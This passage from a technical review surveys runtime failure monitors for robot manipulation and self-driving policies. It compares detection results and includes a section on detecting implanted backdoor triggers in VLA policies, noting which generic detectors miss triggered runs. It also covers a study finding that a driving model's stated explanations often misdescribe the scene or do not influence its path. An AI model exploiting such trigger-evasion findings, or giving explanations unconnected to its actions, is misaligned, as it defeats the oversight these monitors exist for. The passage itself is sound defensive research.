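| Test | ActProbe, seen | STAC, seen | ActProbe, unseen | STAC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 26.7 | 36.4 |
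| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 32.4 | 24.2 | 30.1 | 17.5 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 12.6 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 28.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 11.9 | 25.6 | 13.9 | 28.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 20.3 | 24.6 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

VLA-TuG scored 39 to 48 on the unseen tasks and 67 to 75 on the seen ones. ActProbe often scored below 20. The random alarms behind that figure all come at the first step, so they always count as early, whereas a monitor that detects most failures a second too late would score close to zero. ActProbe's low results therefore don't show that its failure score falls when failure is more likely.

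The two measures score late alarms very differently. The first quarter of a 60-second run lasts 15 seconds. If the robot grasps the wrong object after 6 seconds and the monitor reacts after 12, the alarm helps ActProbe's AUROC but counts as a miss in the re-test. The first-quarter measure may also favor any detector that receives the elapsed time as an input, as ActProbe does. If the time limit is 300 steps, the first quarter lasts 75 steps in a failed run that reaches the limit, but only 40 in a successful run of 160 steps. ActProbe's highest score could therefore be larger in the failed run just because that run's first quarter is longer.

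Timing is probably not the whole explanation. When Podolinsky and colleagues shifted all the failure times later by up to two seconds, every method scored higher, but VLA-TuG's rank among the methods on LIBERO-X didn't change.

The kinds of failure also differ between the benchmarks. On LIBERO-X, 49% of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object or the wrong destination, and in those cases the policy may have been confident and consistent throughout. On LIBERO-10, the share was 14% for π0.5 and 11% for GR00T. ActProbe's scores on seen tasks are also higher on LIBERO-10 (32 to 39) than on LIBERO-X (12 to 20). We would expect this gap if action monitors miss failures in which the policy competently pursues the wrong goal, but the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

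No combination of policy and benchmark appears in both studies. Huang and colleagues used up to 50 runs per task, while the LIBERO-X data contain 10 runs per task. The re-test used 10 samples per planning step for STAC, compared with the 256 that Agia and colleagues used for tasks with several modes. It also applied STAC to VLAs trained on many tasks instead of diffusion policies trained on one task. Each team tested its own method against a rival's, and its own performed better in most settings on unseen tasks.

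The results are reasonably consistent with the view that disagreement between chunks is mainly a sign that something is already going wrong. ACC's results show that this disagreement distinguishes failures from successes quite reliably over whole runs. It is much less certain whether it can warn of the first mistake before it happens. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them.

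### Differences between architectures

How a policy generates actions affects what its failures look like. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compares three simple measures on simulated runs of three policies. These are small policies trained for single tasks, not VLAs as the title suggests. VQ-BeT picks actions from a learned set of discrete codes and then refines them, while Diffusion Policy generates a whole chunk of actions by removing noise. Both ran on Push-T. ACT, the latent-variable policy described earlier, ran on a task in which two arms pass a cube. The table shows the AUROC for predicting failure from each measure, computed over a whole run.

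| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the action reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk, the abruptness of the motion | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Reversals predicted failure for all three policies. Jerk predicted it well only for VQ-BeT, probably because jumps between discrete codes make its motion abrupt, while Diffusion Policy tends to move smoothly even when it fails. Counting speed-limit violations hardly predicted failure for Diffusion Policy or ACT, though speed limits are a common safety check in robot software and may well protect the hardware. Gupta suggests that successful runs of Diffusion Policy contain larger and more decisive movements.

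VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy can be compared fairly directly because both did the same task. ACT did a different task, so its intermediate value for jerk may reflect the task as much as the architecture. The AUROCs come from only 50 to 100 runs per policy. They also include everything the robot did after its first mistake, so a high AUROC for reversals doesn't show that a monitor could have raised the alarm in time. Gupta also notes that no monitor using only actions can detect a valid movement toward the wrong target.

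Failures on real robots also vary between policies. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compared ACT with two VLAs, π0.5 and Wall-X, on the SO-101 robot arm. Unstable grasps and repeated loops were common failures for all three policies, but the VLAs took fewer actions that didn't fit the state of the task. Repeated loops can be hard for action monitors to detect, because a robot that keeps retrying the same motion can produce chunks that agree with one another. Seligmann and colleagues found that ACC tended to miss more of these failures than a detector that compares the policy's internal features with those from its training data.

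## Detecting modes that nobody has labeled

An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them. It needs no failed runs or list of modes, so it can flag a failure that nobody foresaw. Under the definition given at the start, its alarm corresponds to 0, "none of the known modes". This tells an operator that the policy is behaving abnormally, but not which mode it has entered.

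The normal runs can be human demonstrations or successful runs of the policy. The detectors below use them to model the policy's internal features, its observations, or how the scene changes.

### Distance from familiar features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of the normal data, relative to how much those data usually vary in that direction. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a squared distance of 1.05, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20. Both points have ordinary values for each feature, but the second point's combination of values is very unusual.

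Seligmann and colleagues apply this distance to the activations just before a VLA's final layer, which contain one vector f_j for each action j in the chunk. They run the policy once over its fine-tuning data and compute a mean μ_j and a covariance matrix Σ_j for each position in the chunk. At run time, the score is

s = max over j of (f_j − μ_j)ᵀ Σ_j⁻¹ (f_j − μ_j),

so one strange position is enough to raise it. Separate statistics for each position turned out to matter. With one mean and covariance for all positions, the area under the precision-recall curve for X-VLA on a kitchen task fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

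In a flow-matching policy, these activations also depend on the starting noise, so two readings of the same scene would differ just because the noise did. Seligmann and colleagues therefore reuse one fixed noise sample and read the activations at the first step of the flow. The score then depends only on the observation, so it contains no information about which mode the policy's own random draw selected.

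The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an operator who receives only a finished policy may not have. Preparation takes a little over an hour on one GPU. At run time, this detector and ACC, the chunk-consistency score described earlier, together add 1 ms to π0.5's 77 ms and 3 ms to X-VLA's 136 ms.

On the six real tasks, the distance was less accurate than ACC. Its area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.91 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5, compared with 0.95 and 0.83 for ACC. Seligmann and colleagues recommend raising an alarm when either score is high, because each does poorly on some tasks. On these six tasks, the combination averaged 0.94 and 0.77, so it is no more accurate than ACC alone, though it can be faster. On LIBERO-Plus, adding the distance to ACC cut detection time from 0.27 to 0.18 for X-VLA but left it about the same for π0.5 (0.46 and 0.47), with missed failures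 counted as detected at the end of the run.

### Random networks and flow models

Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and engineers train the second to reproduce the first one's output on normal data. The score is the difference between the two outputs. It is small on familiar inputs and usually larger on unfamiliar ones, because the second network was not trained to match the first on those inputs.

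Römer and colleagues apply RND to the features that the policy's own encoder extracts from observations. Because the encoder already exists, the method needs little data. They used 50 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on real robots. They add up the score over a sliding window because a policy can often recover from one odd observation but less often from several in a row.

A flow model can also measure how familiar an observation is. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train one to map between observations from successful demonstrations and random noise. At run time, they map the current observation to a noise vector Z and use its squared length ‖Z‖² as the score. If the observation is familiar, Z should look like an ordinary random draw. In 64 dimensions, the squared length of such a draw averages 64 and usually lies between about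 41 and 87, so a score of 120 would be a strong sign that the observation is unfamiliar.

Xu and colleagues tested this score and several others on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, but these averages use the best-performing score in each test. An engineer who has to pick one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The flow score was the most consistent, and it averaged 69% in tests by Römer and colleagues. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 samples.

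Seligmann and colleagues compared all three measures on the same activations, with the starting noise fixed. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve on their real tasks.

| Measure | X-VLA | π0.5 | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 70 minutes |
| RND | 0.92 | 0.73 | 153 minutes |
| Flow model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 183 minutes |

The differences are small, and most come from a single training run of each network. The choice of features mattered much more. Letting the noise vary lowered RND's area for π0.5 from 0.73 to 0.49. It therefore makes sense to start with the Mahalanobis distance, which requires no training, and to focus on finding stable features.

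### Prediction error of a world model

Each of these scores measures how unusual the current observation is. A world model predicts the robot's next camera and sensor readings from recent observations and actions, so it can also detect an unusual change between ordinary-looking scenes, such as an object sliding too far after a push.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model only on normal runs. To keep it small, they first compressed the images with an existing NVIDIA network, which left fewer than 600,000 parameters to train. The model outputs a distribution over the next compressed image. This gives two possible scores: the prediction error, available once the next image arrives, and the model's uncertainty, available before then and measured as the average standard deviation of the distribution.

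The main test used a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data center. Ward and colleagues trained on 83 normal runs, set thresholds with 7 more, and tested on 7 normal and 9 failed runs. In most of the failed runs, the robot dropped a cable. Accuracy was 87.9% with prediction error, 92.0% with uncertainty, and 89.3% with the flow score. With 16 test runs, the gap between 92.0% and 89.3% corresponds to less than half a run, so the ranking is uncertain.

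A technician steered this robot remotely, so the test shows that the monitor can detect unusual runs but doesn't show whether it can detect a learned policy changing modes. In one failed run, the uncertainty score rose sharply while the gripper still held the cable, which suggests it can provide some warning. The score also rose during three abandoned attempts to grasp a cable, which were not failures but were rare in the training data.

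### Why novelty is not failure

A policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered the images that OpenVLA received on five simulated tasks. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced success from 57 to 17 of 100 runs. OpenVLA had no failures in 100 runs with changed colors, although any detector sensitive to color would have flagged all of them. The absence of failures is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unchanged images, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A detector of altered images would also have missed all 43 of those failures.

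Data from Römer and colleagues show how limited even an ideal novelty detector can be at detecting failures. In their block-sorting task, the policy succeeded in 89% of 100 ordinary runs and 57% of 300 runs with changed blocks and boxes. A detector that flagged exactly the changed runs would catch 129 of the 140 failures but also flag 171 of the 260 successes, giving it a balanced accuracy of only 63%.

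Xu and colleagues ran into this problem on their real robot. They set thresholds from successful runs in the familiar scene, then crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or replaced the cleaning towel with one of a new color. In some of these tests, most scores flagged nearly every run, including the successes. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene worked better, but it requires collecting such runs in each new setting. Xu and colleagues also note that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been reasonable.

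Action monitors tend to miss confident mistakes, and a feature-based detector can miss them too. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that ignores its instruction may have normal-looking features and actions.

### Requiring two warning signs

FIPER, the full method of Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the RND score and the action-chunk entropy are both high. The idea is that a policy will still choose its actions confidently in a new scene it can handle, but not in one it can't. The table shows balanced accuracy on their five tasks. The first column is for the ideal detector of changed scenes from the sorting example, calculated from the published success rates. This detector scores exactly 0.50 on the two real tasks because every test run had a changed scene.

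| Task | Ideal detector of changed scenes | RND score alone | RND and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Push-T | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

FIPER averaged 0.78, the best result in the study, and its alarms came on average after 30% of the maximum run length. Entropy alone averaged 0.74. In the three simulated tasks, adding the RND score to entropy raised accuracy by at most one point. Nearly all of the benefit came from the two real tasks, especially the chair task, and each real task had only 20 test runs. For FIPER and the other methods, the researchers also chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across the same five tasks, so results on a new task may be lower.

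The combined rule caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either score was high caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs, so that rule is useless with these thresholds. A stricter threshold for the combined rule reduced false alarms to 16%, but it caught only 72% of failures and raised its alarms later, 47% of the way through the run.

If the thresholds stay the same, a rule that requires both scores to be high will miss any failure that at least one of the scores misses. When a policy reaches confidently for the wrong object in a strange scene, the RND score may rise while the entropy stays low. When it hesitates in a familiar scene, the entropy may rise while the RND score stays low. A confident mistake in a familiar scene may raise neither score, in which case a looser rule that raises an alarm when either score is high would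 miss it too.

### Implanted behavior as a hard test

The dormant behaviors described at the start, which someone implants by tampering with a policy, are harder to detect because the defender has no example to learn from and each triggered action may look plausible. The monitor must also avoid mistaking an unfamiliar but legitimate task for an attack.

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector for this problem that trains only on normal runs and has two branches. One branch models the tokens that enter the policy's main network. It uses a flow network trained to predict the noise minus X from a mix of tokens X and noise. When the input is X alone, the best prediction is −X, because the noise averages zero. The score is the mean square of X plus the prediction, which should be close to zero for familiar tokens. The network also receives the average token from the previous planning step as context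 for the current tokens.

The other branch models how the policy processes those tokens. A small network predicts how each token's activations will change from one layer to the next, and the score is the average of the largest prediction errors at one chosen pair of layers. A triggered behavior may alter this processing, whereas an unfamiliar task may bring new tokens that the layers still process in a familiar way. The monitor raises an alarm when either branch's score exceeds its threshold.

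The main test used three tampered versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The trigger disrupted the task in the first, redirected the robot to a different goal in the second, and made the gripper open in the third. The detectors were trained on normal runs of three simulated tasks and then monitored seven others. Each cell shows the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate. ReDiffuser is a planning method with an RND-based confidence score.

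| Detector | Disrupted task | Redirected goal | Opened gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| Input tokens only | 100% / 0.6% | 0.6% / 1.1% | 15.2% / 0% |
| Layer changes only | 100% / 0% | 83.4% / 7.4% | 73.6% / 0% |
| ReDiffuser's score | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| RND on observation features | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
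| RND on robot state | 1.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% |
| Flow model of observations | 0% / 2.9% | 0.3% / 41.4% | 10.0% / 40.0% |

Most generic detectors failed badly. Some flagged normal runs of new tasks far more often than triggered ones. For the disrupted task, RND on observation features had an AUROC of 0.000, so every triggered run scored lower than every normal run. Reversing the score would separate the runs perfectly, but a defender would need examples of the attack to know to do this.

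The new tasks seem to be the main source of difficulty. When the detectors were trained on normal runs of all the tasks, the flow model detected 94% to 100% of triggered runs, but with false-alarm rates of 9% to 20%. *TMT*'s detector caught 95% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of at most 1.6%. Detection is therefore much easier when a robot performs a fixed set of tasks than when it takes on new ones.

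The row labeled "RND on observation features" is FIPER's observation score without the entropy condition. At the same threshold, the full method couldn't have detected more triggered runs, because the entropy condition can only remove alarms.

*TMT*'s lead is harder to interpret for two reasons. First, the paper calls its comparison post hoc, so the researchers may have made some choices after seeing results. Second, the branch that models layer changes needs an incident before it is ready. The token branch must flag a suspicious run on a familiar task, and that run's layer-to-layer errors must also be abnormal. The method then picks the pair of layers where the errors stand out most and monitors that pair. No person has to label the incident, but the results on new tasks measure how well the detector recognizes an attack after an earlier occurrence has helped tune it. The generic detectors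 had no such step. On new tasks, the token branch alone detected almost none of the redirected runs, so the tuned branch accounts for nearly all of the advantage there.

*TMT*'s detector also had a smaller lead over RND in other tests of the redirected goal. With π0.5 in simulation, *TMT*'s detector caught 87.7% of triggered runs with no false alarms, while RND on observation features caught 86.7% with a false-alarm rate of 8%. On a real arm, with two tasks for training and two for testing, *TMT*'s detector and RND on the robot's state both caught every triggered run with no false alarms.

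Alarms for the redirected goal came an average of 0.3 planning steps after the trigger, which leaves time to intervene before the robot has done much. For the opened gripper, they came after an average of 5.7 steps, probably too late to keep the robot from dropping what it was holding.

### A detector built for visual triggers

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, start from a more specific idea of what a triggered policy looks like inside. They pass each token's activations through the model's output layer, which gives a score for every entry in a vocabulary of size V. They exponentiate these scores and add them up to get the total evidence E, and then define the token's uncertainty as

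V / (E + 2V).

In normal runs, this uncertainty varies across the image. In the tampered policies studied, a visual trigger made it nearly uniform in the later layers. The monitor combines this sign with the buildup of evidence across layers and an unusual spread of uncertainty in the first layer. It sets its threshold using a small set of normal runs.

The method then searches for the cause by masking small regions of the image, each covering at most about 6% of it, and checking whether the score returns to normal. If masking a region brings the score back to normal, the method fills that region in from its surroundings and lets the policy continue. Otherwise, it switches to a fail-safe response. This makes the alarm more informative than a plain anomaly score, because a person can look at the region that caused it.

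Fu and colleagues tested two kinds of tampering, with 2,000 triggered runs and 2,000 normal runs for each. They detected 99.5% of the triggered runs for one kind and 100% for the other, with no false alarms. Filling in the region raised success from 0% to between 84% and 98%, depending on the task set. On a real arm with the trigger present, the policy succeeded in 1 of 30 attempts on each of two tasks. The defense raised this to 15 and 24, close to the policy's 17 and 28 without the trigger.

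The results in *TMT* are very different. The method of Fu and colleagues again detected every run with a disrupted task, at a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. But it detected only 18% of runs with a redirected goal while flagging 51% of normal runs, and it detected 0.4% of runs with an opened gripper. Training on all the tasks raised detection only to 19% for the redirected goal and 10% for the opened gripper, with false alarms at 22% for both.

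A rival team adapted the method for this comparison, which may have worsened its results. Fu and colleagues claim to cover only visual triggers, and part of the trigger for the opened gripper is a word in the instruction. The result for the redirected goal is harder to explain away, because its trigger is a physical object, which is within their stated scope. In Fu and colleagues' own simulated tests, both kinds of tampering reduced task success to zero without requiring the policy to pursue a particular alternative goal. The uniform uncertainty they found may be a sign that a policy's normal processing has broken down, and a policy that competently pursues another goal may not show it.

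## Monitors for driving policies and the value of internal access

An end-to-end driving policy turns camera images, the car's motion and a route command into a planned path, which is a short list of positions for the next few seconds. A separate controller steers and brakes to follow the path. The path plays the same role as an action chunk in manipulation, and the policy replaces it several times a second.

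Most monitors for driving policies predict whether the current plan will end badly, for example in a collision or a traffic violation within two seconds, rather than identify the maneuver. Researchers test them either in closed loop, where the policy drives a simulated car and its actions affect what happens next, or in open loop, where the policy plans on recorded drives and nobody executes the plan.

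Many driving policies have more clearly organized internal representations than a VLA for manipulation. DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, three often-studied policies, keep separate vectors, called tokens, for each nearby road user, the car itself and pieces of the road map. A monitor with internal access can therefore check each of these kinds of token for signs of danger.

### Separate risk directions for road users, the car and the map

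Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, built a probe around this structure. It learns one risk direction w_s for each source s (road users, the car or the map) and gives each token x from that source the score

ℓ = w_s · x + b_s.

It then pools the scores of all N tokens into one number:

g = τ log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓ_n/τ)].

A sigmoid function turns g into a risk score between 0 and 1. The temperature τ determines how strongly the highest token scores dominate. Suppose τ is 1, and a scene has 100 harmless tokens with a score of −4 and one token, for a car about to cut in, with a score of 4. Averaging the token scores would give a risk score of 0.02, taking the maximum would give 0.98, and SRP's pooling gives 0.36. With 300 harmless tokens, SRP's result falls to 0.17, so the same car counts for less in a busier scene.

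Liang and colleagues trained and tested the probe in closed loop on 220 simulated routes, using 132 for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing. They labeled a frame as positive if the car would collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds. Three extra outputs were trained to predict collisions with moving road users, collisions with fixed objects, and rule violations. They reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85, but each was scored only on its own type of event, so these results don't show how often the three together would identify the right type. Without the extra outputs, the general score's AUROC on DriveTransformer fell from 0.833 to 0.793.

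The main competing monitor was plan consistency, which measures how much the recent plans and controls change. The table shows AUROC per frame, the share of events preceded by an alarm, and the mean lead time in seconds, with missed events counted as zero. The researchers chose the threshold for the "tuned" columns on the test routes, with a frame false-alarm rate of at most 5%. They chose the threshold for the "fixed" columns beforehand on other routes.

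| Policy and monitor | AUROC | Events caught, tuned | Lead time, tuned | Events caught, fixed | Lead time, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer, plan consistency | 0.715 | 51% | 0.63 | 60% | 0.71 |
| DriveTransformer, SRP | 0.833 | 50% | 0.70 | 44% | 0.62 |
| UniAD, plan consistency | 0.751 | 57% | 0.77 | 56% | 0.73 |
| UniAD, SRP | 0.868 | 73% | 1.12 | 77% | 1.16 |
| VAD, plan consistency | 0.810 | 72% | 1.16 | 70% | 1.07 |
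| VAD, SRP | 0.853 | 71% | 1.23 | 81% | 1.40 |

SRP had the higher AUROC on all three policies, but its alarms weren't always more useful. With fixed thresholds, the only kind available in real use, plan consistency caught more events on DriveTransformer and had a lower frame false-alarm rate (4.3% against 5.2%). Its mean lead time there was also longer, because it missed fewer events. For the events each monitor caught, SRP's alarms came earlier on average, about 1.4 seconds ahead against 1.2 for plan consistency.

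For the events SRP caught, the average warning was about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds, calculated by dividing the tuned lead times by the share of events caught. The test doesn't count alarms raised more than two seconds early, so two seconds is the highest possible score. A warning this short could trigger automatic braking, but it probably wouldn't give a driver enough time to take over.

The probe adds only 0.2% to 2.7% to the policy's running time. It achieved AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on 220 new routes without retraining.

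Unlike plan consistency, SRP learned from failures, which gave it an advantage in the comparison so far. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained a logistic regression on the plan-consistency features. On DriveTransformer, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.791, almost the same as SRP without its three extra outputs (0.793), and had a longer mean lead time (0.69 against 0.56 seconds). Much of SRP's advantage on that policy may come from its training rather than from access to the policy's internals. Full SRP still scored well above the regression on UniAD (0.868 against 0.749) and VAD (0.853 against 0.790).

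### Predictive value and added value

A probe on internal activations can predict failure well and still be unnecessary, if the car's speed and planned path already give the same information. Let F be failure, Z the internal activations, and X everything visible from outside. In the notation used earlier for latent codes, the activations have predictive value if I(F; Z) > 0, but getting access to them is worth the effort only if they have added value, meaning that I(F; Z | X) > 0.

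In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether access to VAD's internals improves a monitor. One monitor received VAD's planning representation, the 512 internal numbers that summarize how the car relates to other road users and the map. Another received only 24 numbers: nine for the car's state, three for the driving command and twelve for the six positions on the planned path. A third received both sets. All three were small neural networks, trained the same way and tested in open loop on recorded drives. The table shows their AUROCs for several definitions of failure.

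| Failure | Internals | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan more than 2 m from the human driver's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision the human avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side of the human's path after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
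| Contact with the road edge that the human avoided | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internals predict most of these failures well, but adding them to the outside information never brought a statistically significant gain.

VAD computes its path largely from those internals, so they should contain nearly all the information in the path. But a small network has to find that information among 512 numbers using limited data, whereas the path is only 12 numbers. The outside monitor also receives the car's state directly, and the internals may not preserve all of it.

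A weaker baseline would have led to the opposite conclusion, that the internals do better. For the second failure in the table, the internals reached 0.844, compared with 0.753 for state and command alone and 0.815 for path and command alone. Only the full set beats the internals. SRP's plan-consistency baseline measures changes in recent plans and controls, so it isn't the full set either.

Advani and colleagues found the same pattern in LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images. They tried to predict which maps would have an average error above 0.5 m. Predictions from the network's internals reached an AUROC of 0.780, and predictions from the drawn lanes alone reached 0.825. Adding the internals to the lanes changed the lanes-only AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). A small benefit is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely,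 at least for probes of this kind.

### The circularity worry

The first failure in the table is defined by the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. A monitor that receives the planned path therefore already has one of the two paths used to define the failure, so its success could be partly circular.

Advani and colleagues address the circularity concern with the last two rows. Whether the car comes too close to someone depends on where other road users actually go, and whether it touches the road edge depends on the map. The outside monitor receives neither kind of information, yet it matched the internals on close approaches and beat them on road-edge contact, so circularity doesn't explain the whole result.

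A monitor can also score misleadingly well on the heading test just by recognizing turns, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. The driving command alone, which is little more than "left", "right" or "straight", predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where a warning would matter most, every monitor was close to chance.

The row on distance to other road users is the least convincing part of the audit, because both monitors were poor. A probe that also read VAD's tokens for 32 other road users did no better, at 0.697. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu et al., 2025) reports 0.851 for a similar 1 m limit on the same policy and dataset, using only tokens. The two teams defined and counted near-collisions somewhat differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable,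 but the gap is large enough to suggest that the audit's probes missed useful information in the tokens.

### Predicted paths of other road users

A driving policy often outputs more than the car's planned path. UniAD and VAD also predict where other road users will go, and an outside monitor can use these predictions if the software exposes them. Xiong and colleagues tested how much the predictions help a monitor on four policies in open loop. They labeled a plan as dangerous if another road user would come within 1 m of the car in the next three seconds, which was true of 7% to 8% of plans.

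The simplest monitor is a rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps any predicted path. The second is a small network that reads the policy's tokens. The third reads the same tokens plus the relative positions of the planned and predicted paths. Each cell shows AUROC followed by average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve.

| Policy | Overlap rule | Tokens | Tokens and positions |
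|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.82 / 0.36 | 0.90 / 0.62 |
| VAD | 0.72 / 0.38 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.51 |
| GenAD | 0.77 / 0.44 | 0.87 / 0.46 | 0.90 / 0.56 |
| SparseDrive | 0.78 / 0.48 | 0.88 / 0.46 | 0.91 / 0.55 |

A hand-written rule on the outputs had about the same average precision as the network reading the tokens. The rule is precise when a predicted path overlaps the plan, but it gives every other plan a score of zero, so it can't rank the 39% to 55% of dangerous plans that have no such overlap.

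Adding the predicted positions to the tokens helped on every policy, which shows that outputs add value over internals. The question in the audit is whether internals add value over outputs. Answering it would require a trained monitor that uses only the positions, which Xiong and colleagues did not include in their ablations.

Internals seem most likely to add information when the policy's outputs omit the danger. In 11% to 21% of the dangerous cases, the policy hadn't detected the object, so no overlap rule could catch the danger. The token monitor still ranked most of these cases above normal driving, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.89. But at a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught a smaller share of them than of the other dangerous cases.

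Xiong and colleagues also let each monitor trigger braking in closed-loop simulations designed to cause crashes. Without a monitor, UniAD crashed in 63.9% of runs. Braking reduced this to 33.3% with the overlap rule, 26.5% with the token monitor and 23.7% with tokens and positions. Using the internals helped most with oncoming traffic, where the crash rate was 81.6% with the overlap rule and 43.6% with the token monitor. Every scenario was dangerous, so these runs couldn't measure the harm from unnecessary braking.

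On ordinary recorded drives, the best monitor caught only 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes when allowed one false alarm every two minutes. Catching 71% to 84% required allowing one every 30 seconds. A usable system might tolerate one an hour, but the 50 minutes of test driving are too short to measure performance at that rate.

These studies conflict less than they seem to. SRP beat the output monitors it was compared with, but Liang and colleagues did not test adding its tokens to a full set of outputs, and they explicitly decline to rank internal signals against output signals in general. The audit included that test and found no gain, though it used simple probes on two models in open loop. Its result fits the OpenVLA study, where an external probe did about as well as the internal one. It makes sense to start with the car's state, its planned path and the predicted paths of others, and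 to add internals only if they improve that monitor on the same test drives.

### Stated reasoning as a mode label

Some driving VLAs write a short explanation, such as "change lane to the left because the car ahead is slow", before they output a path. This explanation labels the mode in plain words, without a probe or a list of modes. NVIDIA designed the training data for its driving model Alpamayo R1 so that each explanation belongs to one explicit driving decision and includes only the causes of that decision (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025).

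A monitor can compare the explanation with the planned path and raise an alarm if the path doesn't carry out the stated maneuver. This is useful only if the explanation is right about the scene. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) manually checked 150 explanations from a later version, Alpamayo 1.5. They called an explanation reliable if it fitted what the cameras showed, proposed a safe maneuver and made logical sense.

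Fifty of the explanations, a third of the total, were unreliable, and 43 of those misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Of the 75 explanations for staying in lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 for changing lanes. The label is therefore least trustworthy when the car is choosing between maneuvers, which is when it is most important for monitoring.

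Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 were paired with a path that didn't carry out the stated maneuver. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 consistent ones (3%). A mismatch is a warning sign, although most mismatches are harmless. These rates are based on few cases, and one person labeled most of the data.

Mismatches between an explanation and the car's path can be hard to detect automatically. In one case, the explanation described a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The two were consistent because the road curved right, and relative to its lane the car had moved left, from 1.0 m right of the center to 0.5 m left of it. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the language model judge both the car's raw coordinates and its position relative to the lane. The table shows F1, which combines precision P and recall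 R as 2PR/(P + R). The last column shows the median time per check when the judge had lane positions.

| Judge | F1, raw coordinates | F1, with lane positions | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

A simpler monitor that matched phrases in the explanation to labels for the car's motion scored only 0.38. Every judge did better with lane positions, and a small model that had them beat a much larger one that had only raw coordinates.

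Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Only Jev, which outputs probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, roughly kept up, and it was the least accurate. Successive plans overlap, so checking every one may be unnecessary, but a judge that takes 30 seconds is too slow to prevent a crash.

When given lane positions, every judge flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe ones. In detecting mismatches, requiring two flags in a row raised the Qwen judge's precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered its recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

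All these scores were measured after someone had removed the unreliable explanations. The full set of 150 included 17 unsafe paths, and the main test left out eight of them because their explanations were unreliable. A car on the road would need an automatic way to reject unreliable explanations, which Yu and colleagues leave to future work.

### Whether the text drives the car

An explanation can match the path without influencing it. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for this influence in a driving simulator by replacing only the text.

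For a model called ORION, the stated intention matched the motion in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. But the meaning of the text had little effect on the predicted path. An explanation that ORION had once written while braking shortened the path by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 m. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images.

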